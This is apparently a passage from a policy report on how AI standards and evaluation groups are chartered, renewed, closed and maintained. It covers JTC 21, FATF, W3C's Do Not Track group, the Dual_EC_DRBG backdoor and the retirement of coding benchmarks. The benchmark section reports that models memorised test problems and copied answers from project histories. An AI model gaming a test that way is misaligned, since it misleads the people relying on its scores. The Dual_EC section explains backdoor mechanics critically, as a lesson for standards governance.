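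Between December and July, JTC 21 also divided its first trustworthiness draft into separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. Accuracy and robustness no longer appeared on the Luxembourg list, though the list covers only major standards and JTC 21 may have moved that work elsewhere. Dividing a draft can save time, because members who agree about logging don't have to wait for those who disagree about human oversight. But it also makes more work for small organisations, which have to follow three texts instead of one.

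None of this shows whether the drafting group helped. The drafts might have been even later without it. To judge its effect, an outsider would need to know which texts the group finished, how long it took and how much the working groups changed them afterwards. But CEN and CENELEC's statement did not name the six drafts, and the working groups' minutes are not public. This lack of openness led to the European Ombudsman's request to the Commission in November 2026.

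The deadline that justified the hurry has also moved. In November 2025, about a month after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The law that followed set fixed dates instead. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products that other EU laws already regulate. The remaining standards are still urgent because companies need time to prepare, but saving a few months now matters less than it seemed to in October 2025.

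### From exception to default

CEN and CENELEC described their October measures as "exceptional and temporary", but CEN now plans to make one of them normal practice. Under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a European standard will by default go straight from a positive Enquiry to publication. The committee will have six weeks after the Enquiry to confirm the next step, and will hold a Formal Vote only if it agrees to make technical changes that cannot wait for a future revision. CEN plans to introduce its reforms in two batches, the first in the last quarter of 2026.

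This rule is better than the one JTC 21 received, because the committee can still improve a text after the Enquiry and countries then vote on the changes. But it gives a committee under pressure a reason to postpone good comments. This is most likely to hurt people who first see the draft at the Enquiry, such as a charity that couldn't afford to join the working group.

A new AI standards group could adopt the same default with two safeguards. If a small team writes the draft, the full working group should have to approve it before public consultation. If a comment would change a requirement or a pass mark, any interest category should be able to require the group to decide on it before publication. This would add some time on disputed points, but a text that nobody seriously disputes could still go straight to publication.

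## Setting the time limit and the terms of renewal

JTC 21 missed its first deadline for the AI Act standards, and the Commission gave it a later one. Sponsors often treat deadlines as targets they can move. A date is only a limit if something ends when it passes, so sponsors have to decide what ends, who can prevent that and on what grounds.

### What a time limit ends

The simplest limit is an end date in the group's own charter. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, sets such dates. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) shows that the group began with a term of less than 11 months, from September 2011 to July 2012. Anyone can check whether an end date has passed, but the date applies equally to a group that needs one more month and a group that has achieved nothing.

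A group can instead end when it delivers its work. In June 2026 ISO's technical management board disbanded a task force on strategic planning after accepting its final report, according to ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026). The task force had produced a revised planning template, guidance on filling it in and recommendations for changing the ISO/IEC Directives. Ending on delivery works well when everyone can recognise the finished product, but it sets no limit on a group that never finishes.

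Many standards bodies set a time limit on the project instead of the group. At IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards, a group has four years to complete an approved project, according to IEEE SA's *NesCom PAR Submittal Process* (2024). A group that needs longer must apply before the approval expires. Perry's *Request a PAR Extension* advises applicants to describe what they have done, what remains and why they are late, and tells them not to ask for more than two extra years without a strong reason.

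ISO and IEC can cancel a project before it reaches their 36-month limit. Slides on the 2026 rules by JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's national standards committee and standards association, quote a clause that cancels any project that has not reached its enquiry vote by six months before the limit, or month 30 if the project has no extension.

A working group doesn't always close when its project ends. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a committee's manager can keep an idle group open by citing a "preliminary work item", an idea that nobody has yet put to a vote. Such an item can remain on the programme for 24 months, so a group could stay open that long without an approved project.

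Milestones divide a long term into shorter ones, as the ISO/IEC check at month 30 does. Missing a milestone has no automatic consequence at the IETF, but Salz expects chairs to review theirs about every four months. In *Front-end delays*, Henning Schulzrinne (2005) complained that a disturbing number of fairly short IETF documents took three to five years from first draft to publication. He saw that chairs could make a group look punctual by continually moving its dates, and suggested showing the original deadline next to the current one. A sponsor could also add a reviewer from outside the group, who would have less reason to be lenient about missed dates.

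A sunset clause applies to every group of a certain kind, so nobody has to remember to write it into each charter. Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, a committee of outside advisers to the federal government ends after two years unless the president or the head of the agency renews it. Congress can set a different term for a committee it creates by law.

### Evidence on deadlines and survival

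The best-known study of how groups use a deadline is Connie Gersick's *Time and Transition in Work Teams* (1988), which followed eight teams whose projects lasted between seven days and six months. Each team settled on an approach at its first meeting and kept to it until about halfway through the project, however long the project was. It then dropped much of that approach and adopted a new one, which it followed until the end.

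If standards groups behave like the groups Gersick studied, an outside review will help most near the midpoint, when members are ready to change their plans. The ISO/IEC check comes much later, after five-sixths of the time has passed. The first meeting would also matter more than it may seem, because a group that starts from one company's draft could spend half its time on it.

Gersick studied only eight teams and developed the theory from them, so the study isn't an independent test of it. All eight had deadlines, so the study cannot show that a deadline improves the work. Most standards groups are larger than these teams, last longer and include competitors. A group that expects its sponsor to move the date may not have a recognisable midpoint.

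Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976, requiring its legislature to renew certain agencies or let them end. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) found that 36 states had adopted such laws by 1981 and that a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of time and money, and legislatures closed fewer agencies than supporters had hoped. The reviews can still be useful, because an agency may improve when it has to justify itself. But a sponsor who introduces a sunset clause also has to pay for the reviews.

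Research on how long organisations last is mixed. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 US federal agencies it studied from 1923 still existed in 1973. This method leaves out agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 percent of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. International bodies are also less durable than their reputation suggests. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer existed.

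A working group is easier to close than a federal agency, which has staff, a budget and usually a law establishing it, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a working group would last. They also don't compare similar organisations with and without an end date, which is the comparison a sponsor would most want.

### Who gains by waiting

A deadline changes how members bargain because each compares the proposed text with what will happen if the group runs out of time. A member who prefers that outcome can refuse every compromise and wait for the deadline.

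Suppose a consumer group and an AI developer are negotiating over a safety test in a working group. The consumer group values a strict test at 10 and a loose one at 4, while the developer values them at 2 and 6. If there is no test, the consumer group gets 0 and the developer gets 5. If the working group closes at the deadline even without an agreed text, the developer will reject the strict test, since it gets 5 by waiting and only 2 by agreeing. The consumer group will accept the loose test because it would otherwise get 0.

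Now suppose the sponsor promises to publish the strict test if the two sides can't agree. The consumer group can wait and get 10, so it has no reason to accept the loose test. The promise shifts the advantage to the consumer group without changing either side's preferences.

In the war of attrition model, a participant who doesn't want a standard can hold out for a very long time. A deadline meant to hurry that participant can help it instead, because the participant then knows exactly how long it needs to hold out. When the sponsors set the date, they should also decide what happens on it.

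| If members have not agreed by the date | Who gains by waiting |
|---|---|
| The group closes without a text | Anyone who prefers to have no standard |
| The group automatically gets more time | Anyone who likes things as they are and can afford to keep attending |
| The sponsor publishes the latest draft as provisional | Whoever edited that draft |
| An outside body decides | Whoever that body is likely to favour |

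None of these options is neutral. For most AI evaluation protocols, publishing a provisional draft is probably better than closing without one, because developers can already release their models without an agreed test. But the provisional text would need its own short time limit, and the full group should have approved an earlier version. Otherwise the editors could gain by letting the discussion fail.

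The AI Act provides an example from outside the working group. The Commission planned to link the start of the Act's high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with a latest possible start date. Until that date, a company that wanted the rules to start later would have gained from each month the standards were delayed. The final law removed this incentive by setting fixed dates, so companies will have to follow the rules even if the standards are not ready.

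### The task force that became permanent

The Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to study how criminals moved drug money through banks and what governments should do about it. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), it began with 16 members and agreed on 40 recommendations within about a year. A group with a narrower mandate might have disbanded at that point.

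The FATF instead had five successive terms. Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015) lists three five-year terms, which ran to 2004, followed by two eight-year terms. In April 2019 the ministers responsible for the FATF agreed to make its mandate open-ended from 2020. According to FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), they did so because the body had grown from a temporary forum into a lasting commitment.

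The FATF had behaved like a permanent body for much longer. By 2004 it had 33 members and its own secretariat. In its mandate, the FATF (2004) still described its life-span as "temporary", but asked for eight years for stability and because its job now included terrorist financing. It added that there "could be" a mid-term review, but did not require one.

The renewals gave governments a regular opportunity to end the FATF, but there is little sign that they came close to doing so. The FATF prepared its own 2012 mandate, and the ministers endorsed it. Oxford International Organizations noted that, as of 2015, ministers had never rejected a document that the FATF had adopted. The largest change in the FATF's work came in the middle of a term rather than at a renewal, when it took on terrorist financing in 2001 after the September 11 attacks.

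None of this proves that renewing the FATF was a mistake. Money laundering continued after 1994, and someone still had to update the FATF's recommendations and check whether countries followed them. By 2019 its global network included 205 countries, according to its own thirtieth-anniversary history, though such a history is unlikely to dwell on failures. Making the FATF temporary in the first place looks like a worse decision than renewing it, since governments had given it a problem with no foreseeable end.

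When the ministers removed the FATF's end date, they agreed to meet every two years from 2022 to review its work. A FATF speech to them arguing for the change had suggested every four years. Meeting every two years may lead to closer supervision than the eight-year term did. But the FATF no longer needs governments to renew it in order to continue, as it did before 2020.

### Do Not Track

The W3C group with the 11-month term was responsible for Do Not Track, a signal that a browser sends to ask websites not to track the user. The group lasted more than seven years. W3C extended its charter to April 2014, then December 2015, then December 2016. The charter's history lists the changes to its terms as "none" for each extension.

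The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented many of the companies that would have to respond to the Do Not Track signal, left the group in 2013. Peter Swire, one of the group's chairs, also left. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* carries a news report in which W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum" while Swire and others expressed doubts.

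W3C also polled the participants on what to do next. According to another report on Consumer Watchdog's site, a Microsoft lawyer wanted to keep going. Two of the three chairs would support the existing plan but preferred to finish a Do Not Track tool quickly and deal with other questions later.

W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) describes the specification as largely complete in 2013, and by 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, so the technical part was not the main problem. But the signal only protects people if websites act on it. In January 2017 W3C gave the group a new charter, with the new purpose of showing that Do Not Track could help websites comply with EU privacy law. The group planned to finish the standard by that August.

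It didn't manage this. W3C extended the charter once more, to September 2018, and closed the group on 17 January 2019, more than three months after that extension ended. Jia (2019) explained in the closing notice that adoption had not proceeded, so W3C was republishing the specification as a Note, which is not a W3C standard. The Note, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, refers to insufficient deployment and a lack of planned support.

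An earlier end date would not have made websites respect the signal. Advertisers could carry on as before while the group had no standard, and closing it early without one would also have let them do so. But after the advertisers left, W3C could have made a further extension conditional on a certain number of large websites agreeing to respond to the signal. If none had agreed, governments and the public would have learned several years earlier that this voluntary approach was failing.

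The group also needed few resources. The 2017 charter allotted it a tenth of one W3C employee's time and set an expectation of at least six active participants. A sponsor has little reason to close such a group, and may not notice the burden on outsiders who are waiting for it to finish.

The FATF and W3C's Do Not Track group both continued past their first terms, the FATF by decades and the Do Not Track group by years. The FATF's members were governments that wanted it to continue and could put its recommendations into their own laws, whereas W3C needed companies outside its control to change how they made money. A sponsor considering an extension should first find out whether more time would change the minds of the companies whose cooperation the group needs.

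### What a renewal should require

The EU's High-Level Forum on European Standardisation is a current example of a group that can end only when its mandate expires. It brings together different interests to identify priorities for standards and discuss subjects such as skills. It has 15 workstreams, including one on AI. ETUC reported that a Commission decision of 10 September 2025 had extended the forum's mandate by three years.

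No single document would complete a task like this, so a fixed term suits the forum better than closing it when it delivers a document. The extension keeps the forum running until at least September 2028, after the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply. Before renewing it again, the Commission could check whether the standards the forum prioritised were ready in time and whether companies could use them.

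A formal renewal procedure can still involve little scrutiny. In September 2025, IEEE's committee for new projects considered at least eight extensions in one "bucket motion", including one for P7015, a project on AI literacy, according to minutes from IEEE SA (2025). The members may well have studied each application beforehand, and some delays need little discussion. But if a committee usually approves extensions in batches, working groups will learn to expect approval.

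The IETF is stricter about changes to a group's task. A revised charter needs the same approval as a new one, and Salz's draft rules would disband the working group if the steering group rejected the revision. This prevents a group from taking on a new purpose without approval, but the risk of being disbanded may also discourage a chair from proposing a sensible change.

A sponsor can take something from each of these systems:

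- Someone outside the group should decide, and the group should close if they don't approve a renewal.
- The application should give the original deadline, the work completed, the work remaining and the reason for the delay.
- The extension should be shorter than the first term, and a second one should require a new charter.
- Where a standard depends on people outside the group, the application should include evidence that they intend to use it.

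The reviewer should look at the application two or three months before the end date. If the decision comes in the last week, members will already have accepted other work, and a refusal will leave no time to hand over the files.

### Choosing a length for AI work

The usual argument for short terms in AI is that the models improve while the group is drafting. One measure of this improvement is the 50 percent time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

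Recent estimates suggest that time horizons double about every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires success 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gave roughly four months. If horizons double every *D* months, then over a project of *L* months they grow by a factor of:

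2^(*L*/*D*)

At one doubling every four months, a 36-month project spans nine doublings, or 512-fold growth, while a 12-month project spans three, or eightfold growth. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 36 months |
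|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 times | 6 times | 35 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 23 times | 512 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 71 times | about 5,100 times |

The last column is not a forecast. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut its values for recent models by up to 20 percent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A 512-fold increase from 16 hours would mean tasks that take a person about four years of full-time work, which nobody can currently test. The trend may also slow down. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a standard on bias or record-keeping will become outdated.

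Even the slowest rate in the table is a good reason not to spend three years choosing test problems. But a term can also be too short. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a new working group has up to 12 weeks to hold its first meeting. Once a project has approval, the default comment and voting periods take another 26 weeks. In a one-year term, a group that used all 12 weeks would have 14 weeks left to write the text and answer every comment.

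Each renewal takes time as well. Suppose a group spends the first three months of every term recruiting members and learning the subject, and the last two applying for renewal. It would lose 15 months out of 36 over three one-year terms, but five over a single three-year term. Small organisations would probably suffer most, since consumer bodies were less common in the Commission's temporary expert groups than in its permanent ones. Short terms also favour companies that arrive with a finished draft.

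Sponsors can work out a minimum term by adding up the time for recruitment, drafting, consultation and approval. They can then consider how long the text has to remain useful after publication. If drafting a test takes 12 months and people need to use it for another 12, horizons that double every four months would grow 64 times over those two years. If the group chose its problems at the first meeting, when models could manage 16-hour tasks, the hardest problems would have to be ones that take a person about six months of full-time work.

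If the group chose the problems in month nine instead, the problems would have to last 15 months and allow for about 13-fold growth. If a testing laboratory also replaced them six months after publication, they would have to allow for only about fivefold growth. The group should therefore agree on the scoring rules and reporting requirements first and choose the problems last. A term of 12 to 18 months would then be reasonable for an evaluation protocol, with an outside review halfway through and a separate, shorter schedule for replacing the problems.

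## Closing the group and keeping its standard up to date

A working group can close quickly, but its standard stays in use for as long as laws, certificates, contracts and software refer to it. Sponsors therefore need a plan for closing the group and for withdrawing the standard, which is usually harder.

### What keeps a standard in use

Legal citation gives companies the strongest reason to keep using an old edition of a standard. Companies that follow EN 18286 get a presumption of conformity because the Commission cited it. If JTC 21 publishes a better edition, following it won't give them that presumption until the Commission cites it too, so a cautious company will stay with the old one.

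Certification businesses also have a reason to prefer the current edition. An auditor who has trained staff and sold certificates against one edition must retrain those staff for the next. Contracts discourage revision too, since a hospital that requires forty suppliers to meet a named edition has to amend forty contracts to adopt a new one.

People also build tools around a test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research institute, runs SWE-Bench Pro, a test of how well AI models write software. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its staff fixed faults in the software that runs the test, and charts the scores of models since GPT-4o. If CAIS switched to another test, it would have to redo the setup and start a new chart, and its readers would have to learn what counts as a good score.

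### The argument over keyboards

Economists call this kind of persistence path dependence, meaning the result depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) used the typewriter keyboard as its example. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY in place even though August Dvorak's layout of the 1930s let people type faster.

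Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) put the idea into a model. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier users chose. Suppose a user who prefers A values it at *a* and B at *b*, and gains an extra *r* for each earlier user of the same technology. If *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> people have already chosen each one, this user will choose B when:

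*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > (*a* − *b*)/*r*

If *a* − *b* is 10 and *r* is 0.1, people who prefer A will choose B once B leads by just over 100 users. From then on everybody chooses B and its lead keeps growing. Chance will eventually give one technology such a lead, and it may not be the one that would have served users better in the long run.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the evidence for Dvorak's layout came largely from poorly designed tests, some linked to Dvorak himself, and that a 1956 government study had found no case for retraining typists. They later argued that keeping an old standard is a failure only if people could have known about a better one and switched for less than the switch was worth. When those conditions hold, somebody can usually make money by helping people switch.

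This is a good objection where users can switch alone, as an office can by retraining its own typists. It is weaker for a standard with legal effect, because a company that switches to a better text on its own loses the presumption of conformity. The objection also assumes that the people harmed by a bad standard can pay to replace it, but a job applicant rejected by a badly tested hiring system cannot buy a better test.

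### How ISO and the IETF look after old texts

At ISO and IEC, the parent committee remains responsible for a standard after the working group closes. It reviews the text periodically, but may simply confirm it each time.

The IETF is better at closing groups than at retiring standards. The area director can step in before a group's work is complete if the group cannot finish it or if experience has undermined the assumptions behind it. But Salz's draft rules set no review date for a published text. A revision needs people willing to do it and usually a new or revised charter, so a text that nobody wants to work on stays unchanged.

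The IETF's own rules for working groups are spread across several documents. Salz's draft would replace two of them and incorporate changes from at least four others. Until it takes effect, a new chair has to piece the current rules together.

The IETF's finished standards, unlike its drafts, do not expire. About twenty years ago the IETF considered a procedure that would have reclassified old standards if few people had adopted them or if they put the internet at risk. The group responsible, newtrk, published a draft and planned to submit the procedure for approval in August 2005. The IETF's page for the group still lists that step as not done, though the IETF warns that its records of closed groups are occasionally wrong.

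### Dual_EC_DRBG

Cryptography offers an instructive example of a standard that stayed in place too long. Computers need random numbers to make secret keys, and they usually produce them by stretching a small amount of true randomness with an algorithm. Anyone who can predict the algorithm's output can work out the keys.

In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-90, which specified four algorithms for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's communications and intercepts those of others.

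The algorithm uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. At each step it multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate. It then multiplies *P* by *s* and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as the new secret. Computing *s* from the output is normally too hard for any computer.

But whoever chose the points might know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could recover the point *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

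*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the next secret, so the attacker can now predict every later number. The algorithm drops 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try.

#### The warnings

The doubts had begun by October 2004, according to Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) in *Dual EC*. That month John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors, asked a colleague on the project where *Q* came from. The colleague replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating *Q* and that he was not allowed to discuss that alternative publicly.

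In 2005, members of X9, the American financial standards committee working on a parallel text, learned that the algorithm could contain a back door. In early 2006, academics found another fault, a slight bias in its output. Discarding more of each output would have removed the bias and made a back door impractical, but NIST published the algorithm unchanged.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door at a public conference in August 2007. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought it to a wider audience. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and was "not withdrawing the algorithm at this time".

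On 5 September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. Five days later NIST reopened the standard for comment and advised people to stop using the algorithm. According to Bernstein and colleagues' website, *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST published a draft without the algorithm in April 2014 and the final revision on 24 June 2015, almost eight years after the public demonstration.

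Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency holds *d*. But Bernstein and colleagues report that researchers put their own points into commercial software, so that they knew *d*, and then broke one product's encrypted connections in under three seconds on a small computing cluster.

#### What kept it in place

The algorithm was thousands of times slower than its alternatives, so merit does not explain why it lasted. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, records NIST's explanation that the Defense Department already used the algorithm as specified and that a back door had seemed unlikely. Kelsey's *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* reports that at least one company had also built it into a product.

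NIST had tried to compromise by letting users generate their own points in a way that ruled out a back door. But only products that used the original points could get federal certification, and as far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever generated their own. More than 50 certified products came to include the algorithm.

Bernstein and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the algorithm the default in its software library.

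NIST's procedures made it easy to leave Dual EC DRBG unchanged. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) says that the algorithm had a champion on the committee editing the X9 text, that the editors played down outside criticism, and that NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked. It was also unclear where to send comments when a document was not open for consultation, as was the case in August 2007.

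Removing the algorithm was fairly easy. The same document contained three approved alternatives, and NIST (2014) noted that most affected products already had another generator, so it planned no transition period. The case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test for a failure, because people knew of better options and could switch easily. But most users had been free to choose another generator all along. The algorithm's official approval proved hard to remove, even though NIST could have withdrawn it at any time.

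#### Which review rule might have worked

A fixed review every five years would probably not have helped. NIST took comments on a revised draft in 2011, five years after the first edition, and the January 2012 version still contained the algorithm.

NIST has since set up a board to review its cryptography publications. According to NIST's *Background and Approach*, the board aims to review each one at least every five years, or sooner if issues arise, with one round of public comments before it proposes a decision and another afterwards. Allowing earlier reviews is an improvement, but they depend on NIST accepting that an issue has arisen, and in 2007 NIST knew about the problem but decided it was not serious enough.

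A NIST official later told the Visiting Committee's experts that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

A better rule would start a review whenever someone publishes a credible way to defeat a standard. People who did not write the standard would check the claim within a month or so. If it held up, the owner would suspend the affected part until its supporters showed it was safe. The NSA could not have shown publicly that the original points were safe, because it said it had generated them in a "secure, classified way", so the rule would probably have removed them within months of the 2007 talk.

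A competitor could abuse such a rule by filing weak claims to get a good standard suspended, so somebody independent has to check the claims first. Kelsey doubts that procedures alone would stop another such case, and puts more weight on NIST having its own experts and a different relationship with the NSA.

### Who retires an AI test

AI tests can become useless within a year or two, whereas cryptographers hope an algorithm will last for decades. Often nobody has the authority to withdraw a test that has become useless.

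SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real problem from a public software project and runs hidden tests on its solution. OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 of these problems and in August 2024 released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

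OpenAI audited the 138 problems that one of its models often failed, with at least six engineers checking each. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. Every model OpenAI examined for leaks could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that these were in its training data.

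The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 percent of the set. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. The best score was already 80.9 percent, so there was little room left for genuine improvement. A higher score could even be a bad sign, since GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently partly from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented the benchmark as harder and more resistant to leaks. Models' scores on its public problems then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the problems were broken. Its AI-assisted review found that 200 of the 731 problems were broken, and its human reviewers found 249.

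Others had also noticed faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable problems at 15 to 24 percent. Its author reported this to the test's online repository but got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying answers from the projects' histories.

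None of these critics could retire either test. OpenAI could stop publishing its own scores and advise others to do the same, but nobody had to follow its advice. Four days before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed new results for current models on SWE-bench's official leaderboard. Anyone choosing a model that week could have found new official scores, then a warning not to rely on a well-known version of the test.

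OpenAI was also judging a test on which its own models compete. A developer might drop such a test because its rivals are doing well. There is little sign that OpenAI did so, since it published its methods and examples, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the test "Flawed". But a sponsor should not have to rely on a competitor to decide when a test is no longer useful.

An active owner can fix a test's errors and tell everyone when the test is finished, even if it can't make the test last longer. Epoch AI did both for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 percent of them when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In September, 14 months after the launch, it declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy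 to distinguish between the best models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

### What to settle before the group closes

A group should not close until it has done the following.

1. Hand over the final text and the files behind it, including the test code and the reasons for each pass mark. When NIST staff tried to reconstruct how Dual_EC_DRBG had got into their document, they found it hard to locate old drafts, minutes and internal analyses.

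2. Publish the objections it did not resolve, with its reasons for overruling them. Salz recommends a short history of decisions in the final document. SP 800-90 did not explain where *P* and *Q* came from or what their author could do with them, so an engineer choosing an algorithm had no warning.

3. Confirm that the maintainer chosen at the start has a named post and a budget for the work. An online repository where nobody answers doesn't count.

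4. Open a permanent channel for reporting errors. Kelsey said in 2015 that NIST planned to keep an email address open for each document at all times. The maintainer should also have a deadline for replying, and should publish each report unless doing so would help an attacker.

5. Set a review date and list the events that bring it forward. For an AI test, these could include leaked problems or a top score above 80 percent.

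6. Write the rule for withdrawal. It should say who can suspend the standard, on what evidence, and what people should use in the meantime.

NIST's *Publication Decision Options* is a useful model for the rule on withdrawal. NIST can reaffirm a document, correct it, revise it, move parts of it elsewhere or withdraw it on an announced date. It can also withdraw a document immediately, for example after discovering a harmful technical error. The old text stays online with a cover page marking it as withdrawn, so people can still check which requirements an earlier product had to meet.

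The maintainer also needs to keep its promises about the next edition. CEN plans to hold most late comments until a future revision, which works only if someone is still there to write that revision.

### A standing maintainer or an expiry date

Sponsors can keep a standard current by giving it to a standing maintenance body, which revises it when necessary. They can instead put an expiry date on the standard itself, but then a good standard may lapse because nobody got round to renewing it.

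The cost to companies depends largely on how often they need a new certificate. If a certificate costs €60,000 and a standing body revises the standard every six years, certificates cost a company an average of €10,000 a year. Following the body's drafts might add €4,000, for a total of €14,000 a year.

Now suppose that the text expires every three years and that each renewal requires a new certificate. This costs the company €20,000 a year. If one renewal in five comes late, and the company then has to spend €45,000 proving by other means that it complies with the law, that adds an average of €3,000 a year, for a total of €23,000.

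But the sponsor could let certificates carry over when the maintainer renews the text unchanged. If half the renewals change nothing, the cost falls to €13,000, slightly less than with a standing body. The rule on certificates can therefore matter more than the choice between the two designs.

The average cost of a late renewal does not show how badly it can affect a small firm. A large company can pay €45,000, but a firm with ten employees may have to stop selling its product until the new text is published. An expiry date on a standard with legal effect therefore needs a grace period, during which existing certificates stay valid.

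Neither a standing body nor an expiry date guarantees that anyone will act. NIST was a standing body with full authority over its document, and it kept Dual_EC_DRBG for years after the public warning. An expiry date in 2011 might only have led the same people to reapprove the same text. NIST has also found that a standard can remain in systems for a long time after its official approval ends.

A standing body is better for rules about management and record-keeping, because these rules change slowly and companies spend a lot on following them. An expiry date is better for the problems in an AI test, because few companies need to rebuild anything when the problems change, and an old set can give false reassurance about a dangerous model. Earlier results should stand, marked with the date and version of the test, but developers should not be allowed to use an expired set to test a new model.

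The maintainer should also have a second set of problems ready before the first expires, because a laboratory with only one set will be tempted to keep using it after it has stopped working. NIST could drop Dual_EC_DRBG without a transition period because it had already approved three alternatives.

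## How current AI evaluation groups are set up

Government offices, companies, a non-profit consortium and SC 42 all write methods for testing AI systems. They have not divided the subject among themselves, so a developer may get advice from several of them on how to run the same kind of test. Most have no end date, and they differ more in who may join and who chooses the work than in how long they last.

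### The US government's testing centre

On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is the centre's closest thing to a charter. It keeps the centre within NIST and makes it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

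The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, checks the adversaries' systems for back doors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the centre's job includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". American developers may cooperate more readily with an office that takes their side abroad, but this role also gives foreign regulators a reason to discount its test results, even when the tests are sound.

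The centre's founding statement gives no end date. The administration sets its agenda, and ExecutiveGov reports that the centre has seventeen tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan.

The US center for AI safety is easy to change because a secretary created it by announcement. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that the center had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

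It has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Officials can still use unpublished results, but hospitals can't use them to choose a model and outside researchers can't check the method.

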